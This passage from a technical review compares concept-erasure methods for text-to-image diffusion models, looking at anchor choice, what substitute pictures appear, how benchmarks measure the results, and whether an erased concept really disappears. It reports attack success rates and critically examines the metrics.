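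Wen and colleagues also compared AutoAnchor with anchors chosen by hand, using "grumpy" as the erased concept. On average across six methods, AutoAnchor beat "angry" by 6.0% and "quiet" by 5.6%, but beat "cold" by only 1.2%, so a lucky manual choice can do about as well. "Angry" is the closest in meaning to "grumpy", yet it harmed image quality the most, with an FID of around 227 compared with about 160 for AutoAnchor. But "grumpy" is an unusual test, because an adjective has no obvious replacement.

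The choice of language model had a modest effect. For "Porsche", the average improvement across existing methods ranged from 2.1% with Claude 4.6 to 4.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The number of candidate words mattered more. The improvement rose from 0.3% with five candidates to 1.9% with ten and 5.5% with 30.

All of these results depend on CLIP scores and FID. The comparison table doesn't give the unedited model's scores, so it is hard to tell whether a score of 28.85 for nudity means the concept is gone. Counting exposed body parts would settle this more directly.

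### Optimising what to push away from

Li et al. optimise for resistance to attack. They argue that redirecting one erased prompt to a fixed anchor leaves traces of the wider concept, which attackers can reach through related prompts. Their method looks for a point near the semantic centre of the erased concept, which they call the adversarial erasure target, and uses it to build the training goal. With $c^*$ for an attack prompt that evokes the erased concept and $c'$ for the optimised point, the objective in *AEGIS* is

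$$\min_{\theta'}\Big[\max_{c'}\;\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(c^*)-T(c')\rVert^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2\Big]$$

$$T(c')=\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)-\eta\big[\epsilon_\theta(c')-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\big]$$

The goal $T$ has the same form as ESD's negative guidance, but uses the optimised point $c'$ in place of the erased concept's name. The anchor is therefore whatever lies on the opposite side of the empty prompt from $c'$.

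AGE also maximises a distance, but the minus sign in $T$ reverses the effect of the search. Suppose the attack prompt changes the prediction by $u^*$ and $c'$ changes it by $u'$. Before training, the distance in AEGIS is the length of $u^*+\eta u'$. For a given size of $u'$, this is greatest when $u'$ points the same way as $u^*$, so the search finds a point that represents the erased concept strongly. In AGE the corresponding distance is the length of a difference, which is greatest when the anchor points away from the erased concept. This explains why the maximisation in AEGIS should lead towards the centre of the concept, but only for the start of training.

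AEGIS uses no retained images or prompts. Its preservation term keeps all the weights near their original values, like the penalty in the simplest closed-form edit. When this term conflicts with erasure, AEGIS removes the conflicting part of the preservation step. Suppose erasure calls for a step in the direction $(1,0)$ and preservation for $(-0.5,1)$. The first coordinate of the preservation step would undo some of the erasure, so AEGIS drops it and keeps $(0,1)$. When the two steps don't conflict, it leaves both unchanged.

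Li et al. report that AEGIS markedly reduces attack success rates for a range of concepts, with FID and CLIP scores that match or improve on those of earlier methods. AEGIS doesn't use a list of retained concepts, which removes one source of bias but leaves the objective without a term that specifically protects close neighbours. Pushing the model further from the centre of "English springer" could also move it away from much of what springers share with other spaniels, and the penalty on the weights doesn't depend on whether a change harms those spaniels.

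## Why does the choice matter more for some concepts and algorithms than for others?

Searching for a good anchor takes time and is worthwhile only where the anchor changes the result. This depends partly on the editing algorithm, and the anchor hardly affects the results of some algorithms. It also depends on the concept. For example, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the closed-form editor SPEED with an empty-prompt anchor left recognisable dogs in 97.5% of the pictures for "dog", but recognisable corgis in only 17.5% of the pictures for "corgi".

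### Where in the network an edit takes effect

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model using causal tracing, a technique from research on language models. They erased a concept with SPEED, generated 100 pictures, and continued only if CLIP recognised the concept in fewer than 3% of them. They then replaced one cross-attention layer in the unedited model with its edited version and measured how far the response to the concept fell. They repeated this for each of 16 layers.

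Dividing each layer's effect by the total gives 16 shares, $p_1$ to $p_{16}$. A layer that raises the response counts as zero. The spread of the effect, which the paper calls causal dispersion, is

$$D = \frac{1}{16}\exp\Big(-\sum_{i} p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

If one layer accounts for the whole effect, $D$ is 1/16, or about 0.06. If two layers share the effect equally, $D$ is 2/16, and if all 16 do, $D$ is 1. Multiplying $D$ by 16 therefore gives roughly the number of layers that share the effect.

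Zhang and colleagues also erased each concept with seven kinds of anchor: a sibling, something with a similar function, a lookalike, a superclass, a generic object, an unrelated concept and the empty prompt. An anchor failed if it lowered the response to the erased concept by less than 0.035.

| Category | Dispersion | Equivalent number of layers | Share of the strongest layer | Average response left | Anchors that failed |
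|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 celebrities | 0.229 | 3.7 | 72% | 7% | 3.3% |
| 100 objects | 0.633 | 10.1 | 26% | 81% | 10.9% |
| 101 artist styles | 0.658 | 10.5 | 24% | 86% | 34.7% |

For celebrities, one layer accounts for most of the effect, and almost any anchor works. For objects and styles, the effect is spread over about ten layers and anchors fail more often.

The gap between celebrities and the other two categories is probably exaggerated, because the categories seem to use different measures. The average fall in response and the average share left imply a starting value of about 0.945 for celebrities, but only about 0.3 for objects and styles. The celebrity value looks like a face detector's accuracy, and the others look like CLIP scores. With a single cut-off of 0.035 for the fall, an edit that left a celebrity recognisable in 90% of pictures would count as a success. For objects,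 the same cut-off is about half the drop in CLIP score when SELECT's anchor removed cats completely.

Objects and styles appear to share a scale, so comparing them is safer. Anchors failed three times as often for styles as for objects, but dispersion doesn't explain the difference because it is nearly the same for both. The average fall for styles was 0.043, just above the cut-off, so small changes in the response could move many anchors from success to failure.

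Computing correlations within each category avoids mixing scales. Concepts with more dispersed effects had more failing anchors, with a correlation of 0.42 for styles, 0.37 for celebrities and 0.32 for objects. With about 100 concepts per category, correlations of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. But dispersion accounts for only 10% to 17% of the variation in failure rates, based on the squared correlations. The strongest link was among celebrities, where dispersion had a correlation of −0.69 with the average fall in response.

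Zhang and colleagues' three measures (the average response left, the average fall and the failure rate) reflect how hard a concept is to erase, which is slightly different from how sensitive it is to the choice of anchor. A concept that no anchor could erase would get the worst possible score on all three, although the choice of anchor would make no difference to it. Measuring how much the results vary from one anchor to another would capture sensitivity directly. The reported figures mostly show that concepts with dispersed effects are harder to erase.

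The tracing can understate a layer's role. If two layers can each carry a concept without the other, swapping only one of them changes little, so the tracing shows almost no effect for either. It also covers only SPEED's edit, and another editor might spread its changes differently over the same layers.

### Dogs and corgis

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their argument with "dog" and "corgi". "Dog" covers many breeds that look very different, and its causal effect is spread across more layers than that of "corgi", a fairly uniform kind of animal. The result of erasing "dog" changes noticeably with the anchor, whereas most anchors remove "corgi".

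This explanation is plausible because an edit to "dog" has to work for poodles, huskies and terriers, and the features that distinguish them may depend on different layers. As a rough rule, a developer could put more effort into choosing the anchor when the concept is broad. However, breadth doesn't always predict the outcome. "Pig" is about as general a word as "cat", but SPEED with the empty prompt left 1.5% of pigs recognisable and 85% of cats.

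### An editor that tolerates a poor anchor

Sun and colleagues found that the anchor mattered much less with their rotation method, Orthogonal Concept Erasure, when they compared the empty prompt, random anchors and hand-picked ones on CIFAR-10. Their rule for hand-picking was to choose something in the same broad category as the erased concept but noticeably different from it, such as "dog" for cat, "truck" for automobile and "horse" for deer, although they used "sky" for airplane.

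The overall score is the harmonic mean of the share of erased-class pictures that CLIP no longer recognises and the accuracy on the other nine classes. This score averaged 95.2 with the empty prompt, 96.0 with a random anchor and 97.0 with the chosen anchor. Under SPEED, Zhang and colleagues' corresponding scores were 54.6 with the empty prompt, 64.8 with "ground" and 95.8 with SELECT's anchor.

Part of this difference comes from the metrics. Zhang and colleagues' score has a third component, the removal of synonyms, which lowers the weaker anchors' scores. Applying Sun and colleagues' two-part formula to Zhang and colleagues' averages gives about 69, 77 and 98. This shrinks the gap between the empty prompt and the best anchor from 41 points to 29, still far more than two.

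Scores near 100 also make real differences look small. In Sun and colleagues' test, the model produced over a third fewer recognisable pictures of the erased class with the chosen anchor than with the empty prompt.

Cats also allow a closer comparison, since both groups redirected "cat" to "dog" in the same model. Both edits removed cats almost completely (0% recognised under SPEED and 0.15% under the rotation). The results differed much more with a poor anchor, the empty prompt, which left 85% of cats recognisable under SPEED and 5% under the rotation.

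### How the rotation limits the anchor's influence

The anchor has a weaker role in Sun and colleagues' formula than in UCE or SPEED. Suppose that, after multiplication by the original matrix, the erased concept and the anchor each have a single direction, $u_e$ and $u_a$, both of length 1. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them. The erasure part of the objective then reduces to finding the rotation $P$ that minimises

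$$(u_e - c\,u_a)\cdot P u_e$$

The first term turns the erased concept away from its old direction, whatever the anchor is. The second turns it towards the anchor with strength $c$. If the anchor is at right angles to the erased concept, $c$ is zero and the anchor drops out of the formula, so every such anchor gives the same edit. If the anchor and the erased concept have the same direction, the bracket is zero and the edit does not push the concept away.

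For example, let the erased concept be at $(1, 0)$ and the anchor at $(0.6, 0.8)$, so that $c = 0.6$. The bracket is $(0.64, -0.48)$, and the rotation that minimises the product sends the erased concept to $(-0.8, 0.6)$, which is past the anchor and at right angles to it. The preservation terms resist this rotation, so the concept should end up somewhere between $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$. In UCE's formula, by contrast, the anchor is the exact target for the edited concept.

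This probably explains much of the tolerance for random and empty anchors. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures may end up between concepts instead of matching the anchor, so the method is less suitable when a developer wants a particular replacement.

The two editors also limit damage in different ways. SPEED protects a list of concepts, which contained only five unrelated names in Zhang and colleagues' fixed-anchor tests. Sun and colleagues protect an average over all the words in 30,000 COCO captions, along with a set of neighbours. They change only the key matrices, while Zhang and colleagues' SPEED edits changed both the key and value matrices.

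### Settings can matter as much as anchors

SPEED gives very different results in the two papers. Sun and colleagues ran it with its default settings as a baseline, and it left only 0.36% of cats and 1.3% of dogs recognisable. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with fixed anchors, most cats and dogs were still recognisable. The prompts and the labels CLIP could choose from may have differed as well as the settings, so it isn't clear what caused the difference. But the default version was also uneven across concepts, leaving 58% of airplanes and 38% of birds recognisable. A large improvement from a new anchor may therefore partly reflect a baseline that was not working well.

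Sun and colleagues' results also depend on the weight given to erasure. When they erased 100 celebrities at once, doubling that weight from 600 to 1,200 cut recognition of the erased people from 7.7% to 2.0%, but it also cut recognition of the retained people from 93.5% to 89.7%. Changing the anchor moved recognition of the erased people only between 3.4% and 4.5%.

Tests that use the same anchors with two different editors are more informative. Zhang and colleagues did this for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. SELECT used specific scenes such as "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves" instead of "a person wearing clothes". NudeNet detected 647 exposed body parts in the unedited model's images.

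| Anchor | SPEED | MACE |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 265 | not tested |
| "A person wearing clothes" | 75 | 80 |
| SELECT's clothed scenes | 15 | 33 |

Replacing the general anchor with specific scenes cut the count by 80% under SPEED and by 59% under MACE. The smaller effect under MACE makes sense, because one of its stages suppresses attention to the erased phrase without using an anchor. But the specific scenes reduced general image quality, raising FID on everyday captions from 25.8 to 31.6 with SPEED and from 9.2 to 14.3 with MACE.

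### Methods that need no replacement

Some methods don't need an anchor. Forget-Me-Not reduces attention to the erased words, and *SDErasure* (ICLR 2026) can run with or without an anchor. Avoiding the choice doesn't guarantee a good edit. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, CLIP still recognised about 97% of erased CIFAR-10 objects after Forget-Me-Not. Concept Ablation, which redirects to an anchor, did no better.

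*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses anchors differently and retrains only the image model's text encoder. For nudity removal, a language model wrote 50 explicit prompts and five harmless versions of each, giving 250 pairs, such as "topless woman in garden" and "woman in floral summer dress in garden".

A small classifier, the discriminator, learns to distinguish explicit prompts from harmless ones using the encoder's output for each word. The encoder learns to produce outputs for explicit prompts that the discriminator classifies as harmless, and the two take turns training. A second loss keeps the encoder's output for harmless prompts close to the original encoder's. Training takes about five seconds.

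A simple bound motivates this design. Let $r_e$ be the chance that the edited model shows nudity for an explicit prompt, and $r_a$ the chance that it does so for a harmless one. Then

$$r_e \le r_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d$$

where $d$ measures how well the best possible classifier can separate the two kinds of prompt after encoding. Suppose that this classifier flags 30% of the explicit prompts and 10% of the harmless ones. The difference is 0.2, so $d$ is 0.4, and the edited model can show nudity for explicit prompts at most 20 percentage points more often than for harmless ones. If no classifier can separate them, the two rates must be equal. The bound covers only prompts like those in the explicit set, so it promises nothing about an attacker's unusual wording.

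Editing the text encoder may also avoid the problem of dispersed effects. Every cross-attention layer receives the encoder's output, so one change there reaches all of them. Farashah and colleagues cite earlier work that found visual attributes concentrated in a few parts of the text encoder but spread widely through the image network. They didn't measure whether this makes broad concepts easier to erase.

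### Deleting the word instead of replacing it

Farashah and colleagues argue that their anchors only mark the safe side of a boundary, and that training pushes explicit prompts across it without matching any of them to a particular replacement. To test this, they rebuilt the harmless prompts by deleting the explicit word without replacing it, so that "naked woman standing at the beach" became "woman standing at the beach". They also added light paraphrases, none of which mentioned clothing, and kept all other settings the same.

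The table shows how often three sets of adversarial prompts still produced nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, according to NudeNet.

| Harmless prompts | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 93.20% | 98.13% | 86.40% | 92.58% |
| With safe substitutes | 1.20% | 0.00% | 2.21% | 1.14% |
| With the word deleted | 4.00% | 0.93% | 2.57% | 2.50% |

Erasure still worked, and the CLIP score on everyday captions was the same for both versions (30.65). The average success rate of the attacks more than doubled, but from a very low base. Judging from the percentages, Ring-A-Bell has 107 prompts and P4D has 272, so the two versions differ by a single picture on each set. Only the increase on MMA, from about 12 to 40 pictures in 1,000, looks larger than chance.

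Farashah and colleagues attribute the increase to ambiguous prompts. "A woman taking a bath" contains no explicit word, but the model still associates it with nudity. This is the same superclass problem, but here the effect is only a few percentage points.

Other design choices had larger effects than the wording of the anchors. Aligning only the explicit words during training, instead of the whole prompt, raised the average attack success rate to 11.8%, because the encoder spreads the concept to neighbouring words. Varying the weights of the two losses moved the average between 0.4% and 5.0%.

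The claim that the anchors aren't replacements partly conflicts with the paper's theory. Its proof describes an ideal end point where explicit and harmless prompts have identical distributions after encoding, so the harmless prompts would determine what the model draws for the explicit ones. The actual training lasts only two passes through the 250 pairs. The encoder's outputs for the two kinds of prompt became harder to separate, but the anchors might matter more if training continued.

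The test also covers only one concept, and both sets of anchors describe the same subjects and scenes as the explicit prompts. It doesn't show what would happen if the harmless anchor prompts were about something unrelated, such as garbage trucks.

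## What appears when someone prompts for the erased concept?

Most prompts for an erased concept also ask for something else, such as a place, an action or a painting style. After an edit that removes Brad Pitt, the prompt "Brad Pitt laughing in a park" might produce a stranger laughing in a park, another famous actor, a park with nobody in it, or a man with a deformed face. A detector that checks only for Brad Pitt would probably count all four as successes, even though they are very different results for the user.

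### Letting the user choose the substitute

Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, made the substitute an explicit setting. To erase Brad Pitt from Stable Diffusion 1.4, they had the unedited model draw 1,000 pictures of "a middle aged man" and trained the model to produce pictures like these for "Brad Pitt". Their training objective, which the program maximises, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(x\mid c_e)}\big[\log p_{\theta'}(x\mid c_e)\big]-\lambda\sum_i\frac{F_i}{2}(\theta'_i-\theta_i)^2+\mathbb{E}_{p(x\mid c_r)}\big[\log p_{\theta'}(x\mid c_r)\big]$$

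Here $q$ is the distribution of substitute pictures. The first term rewards the model for generating them when the prompt names the erased concept. The second penalises changes to each weight in proportion to $F_i$, which measures how strongly the model's output depends on that weight. The third retrains the model on 5,000 pictures that the original model generated from a wide range of other prompts.

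Heng and Soh also showed that if the model learns the substitutes exactly, the average log-probability it gives to real pictures of the concept falls by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those pictures and the substitutes. By this measure, the best substitute is the one least like the erased concept, so random noise does very well. When they redirected "0" to noise in a small model that draws handwritten digits, a classifier's average probability of seeing a zero fell from 96.7% to 5.8%. But the model then produces noise when a user asks for a zero. The theorem covers only removal, so it can favour substitutes that no user would want.

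For Stable Diffusion they chose realistic substitutes and compared the results with those of two other methods, ESD-x and SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion). SLD leaves the model's weights unchanged and steers each picture away from the concept during generation. They generated 1,000 pictures per actor from 50 prompts. A celebrity detector checked each picture for a face and, if it found one, estimated the probability that it belonged to the erased actor.

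| Method | Brad Pitt: pictures with no face | Brad Pitt: average probability | Angelina Jolie: pictures with no face | Angelina Jolie: average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 10.4% | 0.606 | 11.7% | 0.738 |
| SLD | 14.1% | 0.005 | 11.9% | 0.033 |
| ESD-x | 34.7% | 0.020 | 32.6% | 0.034 |
| Selective Amnesia | 5.8% | 0.075 | 4.4% | 0.077 |

With ESD-x, about a third of the pictures had no face, and some had nothing to do with the prompt. SLD kept the faces but tended to distort them, which Heng and Soh suspect is why its probabilities are so low. Selective Amnesia nearly always drew a person. Its probabilities were the highest of the three methods, but a few pictures account for most of the average. Heng and Soh looked at the five that scored highest for Brad Pitt and thought only one might pass for him.

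An image can contain a face but leave out the rest of the prompt. Selective Amnesia drew faces more often than the unedited model did, perhaps because it trained on pictures generated from a prompt that mentions only a man or a woman. The sample pictures are better evidence that the rest of the prompt survived, since they show ordinary people in the settings that the prompts describe.

In a second version, Heng and Soh replaced the actors with clowns, and the model put clowns in those settings just as readily. They noted that they were testing an unrelated substitute, not calling the actors clowns. They also redirected Van Gogh's style to pop art, and the prompt "a painting of a lion in van gogh style" still produced a lion, with elements of pop art. In these examples, a distant substitute fitted into the rest of the prompt about as well as a close one.

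### What other anchors put in the picture

ESD is not given a replacement concept, and its images often lose the rest of the prompt's content along with the erased concept. In a Stable Diffusion 1.5 test from *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024), ESD removed the Eiffel Tower but produced pictures completely unrelated to the prompt. SPM, another fine-tuning method, did the same. ESD also produced photorealistic pictures for a prompt that asked for a painting.

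An empty-prompt anchor can have a similar effect. In *Six-CD*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024) used SDD to remove Iron Man, then prompted the model for Iron Man watching fireworks by a lake at night. The result showed neither Iron Man nor fireworks. The words around an erased name can lose their influence too, as in the sunflower pictures from SDD's training.

With a category anchor, prompting for the erased concept produces some member of the category. In the Stable Diffusion 1.5 test, UCE with "fruit" as the anchor produced various kinds of fruit. A sibling anchor produces a recognisable, closely related concept. When Zhang and colleagues erased a dog breed with MACE, a fixed anchor produced badly deformed pictures, while SELECT's anchor produced a recognisable dog of another breed. Each group picked its own example pictures, so the pictures show that these outcomes happen but not how often.

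### Nudity

A substitute for nudity is hard to choose because nudity is a state of a person, and the person should usually stay in the picture. Heng and Soh's method, Selective Amnesia, replaced nudity with "a person wearing clothes". On the 4,703 prompts of I2P, this reduced NudeNet's count of exposed body parts from 809 to 292. ESD-u reduced the count to 133, but it often drew scenes unrelated to the prompt. The nude pictures that Selective Amnesia still produced came mostly from prompts that didn't mention nudity but named an artistic style or figure associated with it.

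Zhang and colleagues considered "a person wearing clothes" too vague to cancel out nudity. SELECT keeps the person and adds an occupation with clothes that cover the body. Its candidates include a beekeeper in a protective suit, a firefighter in full gear and a scuba diver in a wetsuit for "nudity", and a dentist examining a patient's teeth for "sexual". Its fluency score favours anchors that read naturally in the prompt, and it chose "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves" and a gardener planting flowers in a public park.

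The table repeats the total counts for SPEED and MACE and adds other measures from the same test, which used I2P and Stable Diffusion 1.4. The fourth column leaves out armpits, bellies and feet, which NudeNet also counts as exposed body parts. The last two columns cover images generated from ordinary captions.

| Editor | Anchor | Exposed body parts | Breasts, genitals and buttocks only | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
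|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 647 | 336 | 31.3 | not given |
| SPEED | Empty prompt | 265 | 136 | 27.0 | 40.9 |
| SPEED | "A person wearing clothes" | 75 | 42 | 30.3 | 25.8 |
| SPEED | Gardener | 15 | 9 | 28.3 | 31.6 |
| MACE | "A person wearing clothes" | 80 | 32 | 29.7 | 9.2 |
| MACE | Gardener | 33 | 11 | 29.1 | 14.3 |

With SPEED, the empty prompt was the worst anchor on every measure. It contains nothing that opposes the erased concept. "A person wearing clothes" opposes it only loosely, because someone in a swimsuit or a sleeveless top is also wearing clothes. An anchor that specifies overalls and long sleeves is much more restrictive.

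Longer sleeves alone could lower the count by hiding armpits. But with the gardener, the count also falls when it includes only breasts, genitals and buttocks, from 42 to 9 under SPEED and from 32 to 11 under MACE. The smallest numbers are less reliable. Under MACE, detections of male genitals rose from none to four with the gardener, but those could be mistakes. Heng and Soh checked 16 of their own pictures that NudeNet had flagged for female genitals and found six false alarms.

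Using the gardener also affected ordinary pictures. FID rose, and the CLIP score fell by two points under SPEED and by about half a point under MACE. Zhang and colleagues give no FID for the unedited model, and scores like 9.2 are well below the 16 or so that other groups report when they compare that model's pictures with real photographs, so they probably calculated FID against the unedited model's pictures. If so, the higher FID means that ordinary pictures changed more, not necessarily that they got worse. The lower CLIP scores suggest that they did get slightly worse, at least at matching their captions.

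Zhang and colleagues don't explain this damage, but it fits the simple closed-form edit, which does more damage when the anchor is further from the erased concept. A gardener in a park is probably further from "nudity" than a clothed person is, and everyday captions often mention people, whose representations in the model overlap with that of nudity.

Whether the gardener is worth the damage to ordinary pictures depends on how often users try to produce nudity. If Zhang and colleagues drew one picture for each I2P prompt, as Heng and Soh did, the 75 detections with the clothed person came from at most 1.6% of pictures, and the 15 with the gardener from at most 0.3%. The gardener therefore prevents nudity in fewer than two pictures in a hundred, even on prompts chosen because they tend to produce inappropriate images. A public service that children use might accept worse ordinary pictures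 in return, but a tool for professional illustrators might not. The editing method also matters. MACE with the gardener had fewer detections and a lower FID than SPEED with the clothed person, although its CLIP score was about one point lower.

None of these columns describes the picture the user gets. If the redirection worked fully, a request for a nude bather by a lake would produce a gardener in overalls, perhaps with flower beds in place of the lake. Zhang and colleagues chose their anchors to keep the subject and the context, but for nudity they didn't measure whether the edited model kept them. Farashah and colleagues address this more directly by using paired prompts that keep the scene.

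### When the substitute is somebody else

SELECT uses other real people as anchors for celebrities. It instructs its language model to name a specific celebrity, preferably from the same profession, and not to give general answers such as "person" or "a woman". Lupita Nyong'o is the anchor for about 15 of the 100 erased celebrities, including Adam Driver, and Kamala Harris is the anchor for Hillary Clinton.

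Ren and colleagues list fake pictures of celebrities in jail among the misuses that erasure should prevent. If SELECT's redirection works as intended, a request for Adam Driver in jail produces a picture of Nyong'o in jail. This counts as a success because the celebrity detector checks only for the erased face. Some anchors, such as Keanu Reeves and David Bowie, are also on the list of retained celebrities, so the edit protects the model's ability to draw them accurately. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this harm to the people used as anchors.

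Using real people as substitutes, instead of the anchor "a person", lowered recognition of the erased celebrities from 24.2% to 12.7% under SPEED. Under MACE, which already removed nearly all of them, it fell from 2.5% to 1.6%, but recognition of the retained celebrities also fell, from 79.0% to 76.9%. Using real people this way is hard to justify for such a small improvement.

Artists raise the same problem, since the obvious sibling for one artist is another. Kumari and colleagues wanted every creator to be able to opt out, but redirecting one living artist to another would make the model imitate the second whenever someone prompts for the first. SELECT avoids this because none of its anchors for 100 artists names an artist. They are movements, such as Cubism and Ukiyo-e, or descriptions of a style.

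A generic replacement such as "a person" doesn't single anyone out, but the model still has to give that person an age, a sex and a skin colour. Heng and Soh chose the age and sex themselves, replacing Brad Pitt with a middle-aged man and Angelina Jolie with a middle-aged woman. With plain "a person", the model defaults to whatever was most common in its training images. Gandikota and colleagues built a correction for such defaults because the model tended to draw some professions as one sex or race. If the default person were a white man, redirecting 100 celebrities of many backgrounds to "a person" would turn most of them into white men. The usual tests would miss this because they don't record what the new faces look like.

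Users may also mistake the substitute for the real thing. Many people would accept a Clumber spaniel as an English springer, or a stranger as a minor historical figure, though few would accept a stranger as Brad Pitt. The risk is greatest with close anchors, which also tend to do the least damage to retained concepts. A teacher making a worksheet on dog breeds would be better off with an obviously broken picture than with a convincing one of the wrong dog. Heng and Soh warn that someone could use controlled replacement maliciously, for example to erase historical events, and a plausible substitute would make such misuse harder to notice.

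When the picture visibly fails, the user loses the park and the fireworks along with the erased person, and a distorted face can be disturbing. A filter can make the refusal clear without showing a broken picture. *Espresso* (2024) checks each finished picture and, if it detects the unwanted concept, returns the same stock replacement image that Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses. But Ren and colleagues point out that anyone with an open model's source code can easily switch such a detector off.

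For nudity, a plausible substitute is probably better. A user who asked for a nude and gets a gardener can see that the model changed the request, and the gardener isn't a real person. For named people, a generic stranger does less harm than another celebrity. A service could also add a notice whenever a prompt contains an erased name, though this would miss prompts that describe the person without naming them. When the user needs the exact thing, as with the dog breeds, an obvious failure or an explicit refusal is safer than a closely related substitute.

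### Scoring the replacement

Researchers rarely measure the quality of pictures generated from prompts that mention the erased concept, or check whether those pictures still match the rest of the prompt. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* compares its tests with those of six earlier methods and four earlier benchmarks, and none of those ten did either. Most checked quality and alignment only on prompts that don't mention the erased concept.

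FID doesn't suit prompts for the erased concept, as AdvAnchor's results showed, because there is no obvious reference set. The original model's pictures contain the concept, so a successful edit should produce different ones. The benchmark instead uses an aesthetic score, which rates each picture separately, on about 10,000 prompts per concept. This score would catch deformed faces, but an attractive landscape would score well even if the prompt asked for a man in a tuxedo.

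The benchmark's selective alignment score measures whether the generated image contains the other things in the prompt. A language model lists every physical thing in the prompt except the erased concept and writes a question about each. A vision-language model answers the questions for the generated image, and the score is the share of yes answers. For "Mickey Mouse is eating a burger", the question would be whether there is a burger. An image of a burger alone would pass, because the questions cover objects and not actions, and none of them checks whether anyone has replaced Mickey Mouse.

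*EraseBench* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) uses similar questions but includes the main subject. For a prompt describing a tiger on a rocky outcrop with mountains and blue sky behind it, three of the six questions concern the tiger and three the background, so a picture with only the right background scores 50 out of 100. *EraseBench* applies these questions to neighbours of the erased concept, which the model should still draw. If the tiger were the erased concept, the same questions would penalise a correct edit, so selective alignment leaves the erased concept out of its questions.

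Ren and colleagues measure the same property with CLIP. They write each prompt in two versions, such as "{celebrity} is dancing in the rain" and "dancing in the rain". The edited model generates an image from the first version, and the score is the similarity between that image and the second version. This takes little compute and covers actions as well as objects. But an edit that does nothing would also score well, because the image would still show the celebrity dancing in the rain, so the score is useful only alongside a measure of whether the concept was removed.

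*Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024), which introduced AP, calls the CLIP score the most suitable existing measure of whether a picture contains a concept, but warns that the score is less reliable for nudity because CLIP's training data included no explicit images. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* leaves explicit content out of its selective alignment test because such concepts tend to affect the whole prompt. Plausibility is therefore hardest to measure for nudity, the concept for which researchers have compared substitutes in the most detail.

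If a prompt named Adam Driver and the model produced a picture of Lupita Nyong'o dancing in the rain, the picture would do well on all these tests. Detecting the problem would take a further check, such as running the celebrity detector on prompts for erased people and recording every name it returns. This would need no new tools, because the detector that Heng and Soh used recognises 2,306 people. They also suggested having people judge the results, which would help show whether users mistake a substitute for the real thing.

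## Does redirecting a concept remove it from the model?

If a developer redirects "Brad Pitt" to "a middle aged man" and the model then draws a stranger, this shows only that the name no longer produces the actor's face. The model may have lost the ability to draw him, or it may still be able to draw him from other inputs. A test that prompts for Brad Pitt by name can't distinguish these cases, but one that uses a description or a half-finished picture of him can.

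Redirection tends to change what a concept's name produces without removing the concept, because its objective covers only prompts that name the concept. The edit counts as finished once the model responds to those prompts as it does to the anchor. Shi and colleagues likewise define completeness over prompts that contain the concept's own words. According to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), edits that depend on particular prompts can miss the broader concept, which then returns under similar wording. AEGIS starts from the same criticism.

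The simple closed-form edit can leave much of a concept in the model. It changes the key and value matrices but not the layers that turn their output into fur and floppy ears. Any other phrase moves only in proportion to its overlap with the erased name. In the earlier worked example, the erased concept is at $(1, 0)$. If a phrase at $(0.3, 0.95)$ also made the original model draw a springer, the edit would move that phrase only 30% as far as it moves the name.

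The edited layer can also still produce its old output. In the example, the embedding $(1.67, -1.33)$ now gives exactly what $(1, 0)$ gave before the edit, though that embedding may not match any word. The exception is an anchor exactly at right angles to the erased concept, such as $(0, 1)$. With that anchor, all of the layer's outputs fall on one line, and no embedding produces the old output. Real embeddings are unlikely to be exactly at right angles.

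Overlap also creates a conflict between erasing a concept completely and preserving its neighbours. If a synonym and a neighbour overlap equally with the erased name, the formula moves them equally far, although the developer wants to erase the synonym and keep the neighbour. The formula treats them the same unless someone lists which concepts to erase or keep.

### Testing for what remains

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Kevin Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the difference between renaming and loss on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Renaming, which they call "guidance-based avoidance", interferes with how the prompt steers the picture and may leave the underlying knowledge intact. Loss, which they call "destruction-based removal", makes the model unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input, so a prompt for the concept should lead to something nearby that the model can still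 draw.

They erased ten objects and three artists' styles using seven methods: UCE, RECE, ESD-x, ESD-u, gradient ascent, a task-vector method and STEREO. Gradient ascent, which Kumari and colleagues tried first and then dropped, trains the model to do worse on pictures of the concept. The task-vector method fine-tunes the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. STEREO uses adversarial training.

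In one test, the unedited model runs the first five or ten of 50 denoising steps and the edited model runs the rest. If the edited model has lost the concept, it should turn the unfinished picture into something else. Another test adds extra random noise at each step, which can move the picture off the path set by the edit. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept in each test, and how often it recognised the concepts the edit should have kept.

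| Method | Prompt by name | Finished after 5 steps | Finished after 10 steps | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
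| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods seem to work when the prompt names the concept, but their results differ sharply with the unfinished pictures. The classifier recognised the concept in 78.0% of the unedited model's pictures and in 42.7% of UCE's after only five borrowed steps, which is more than half the original rate. Deliberate attacks on the edited models divided the methods in roughly the same way.

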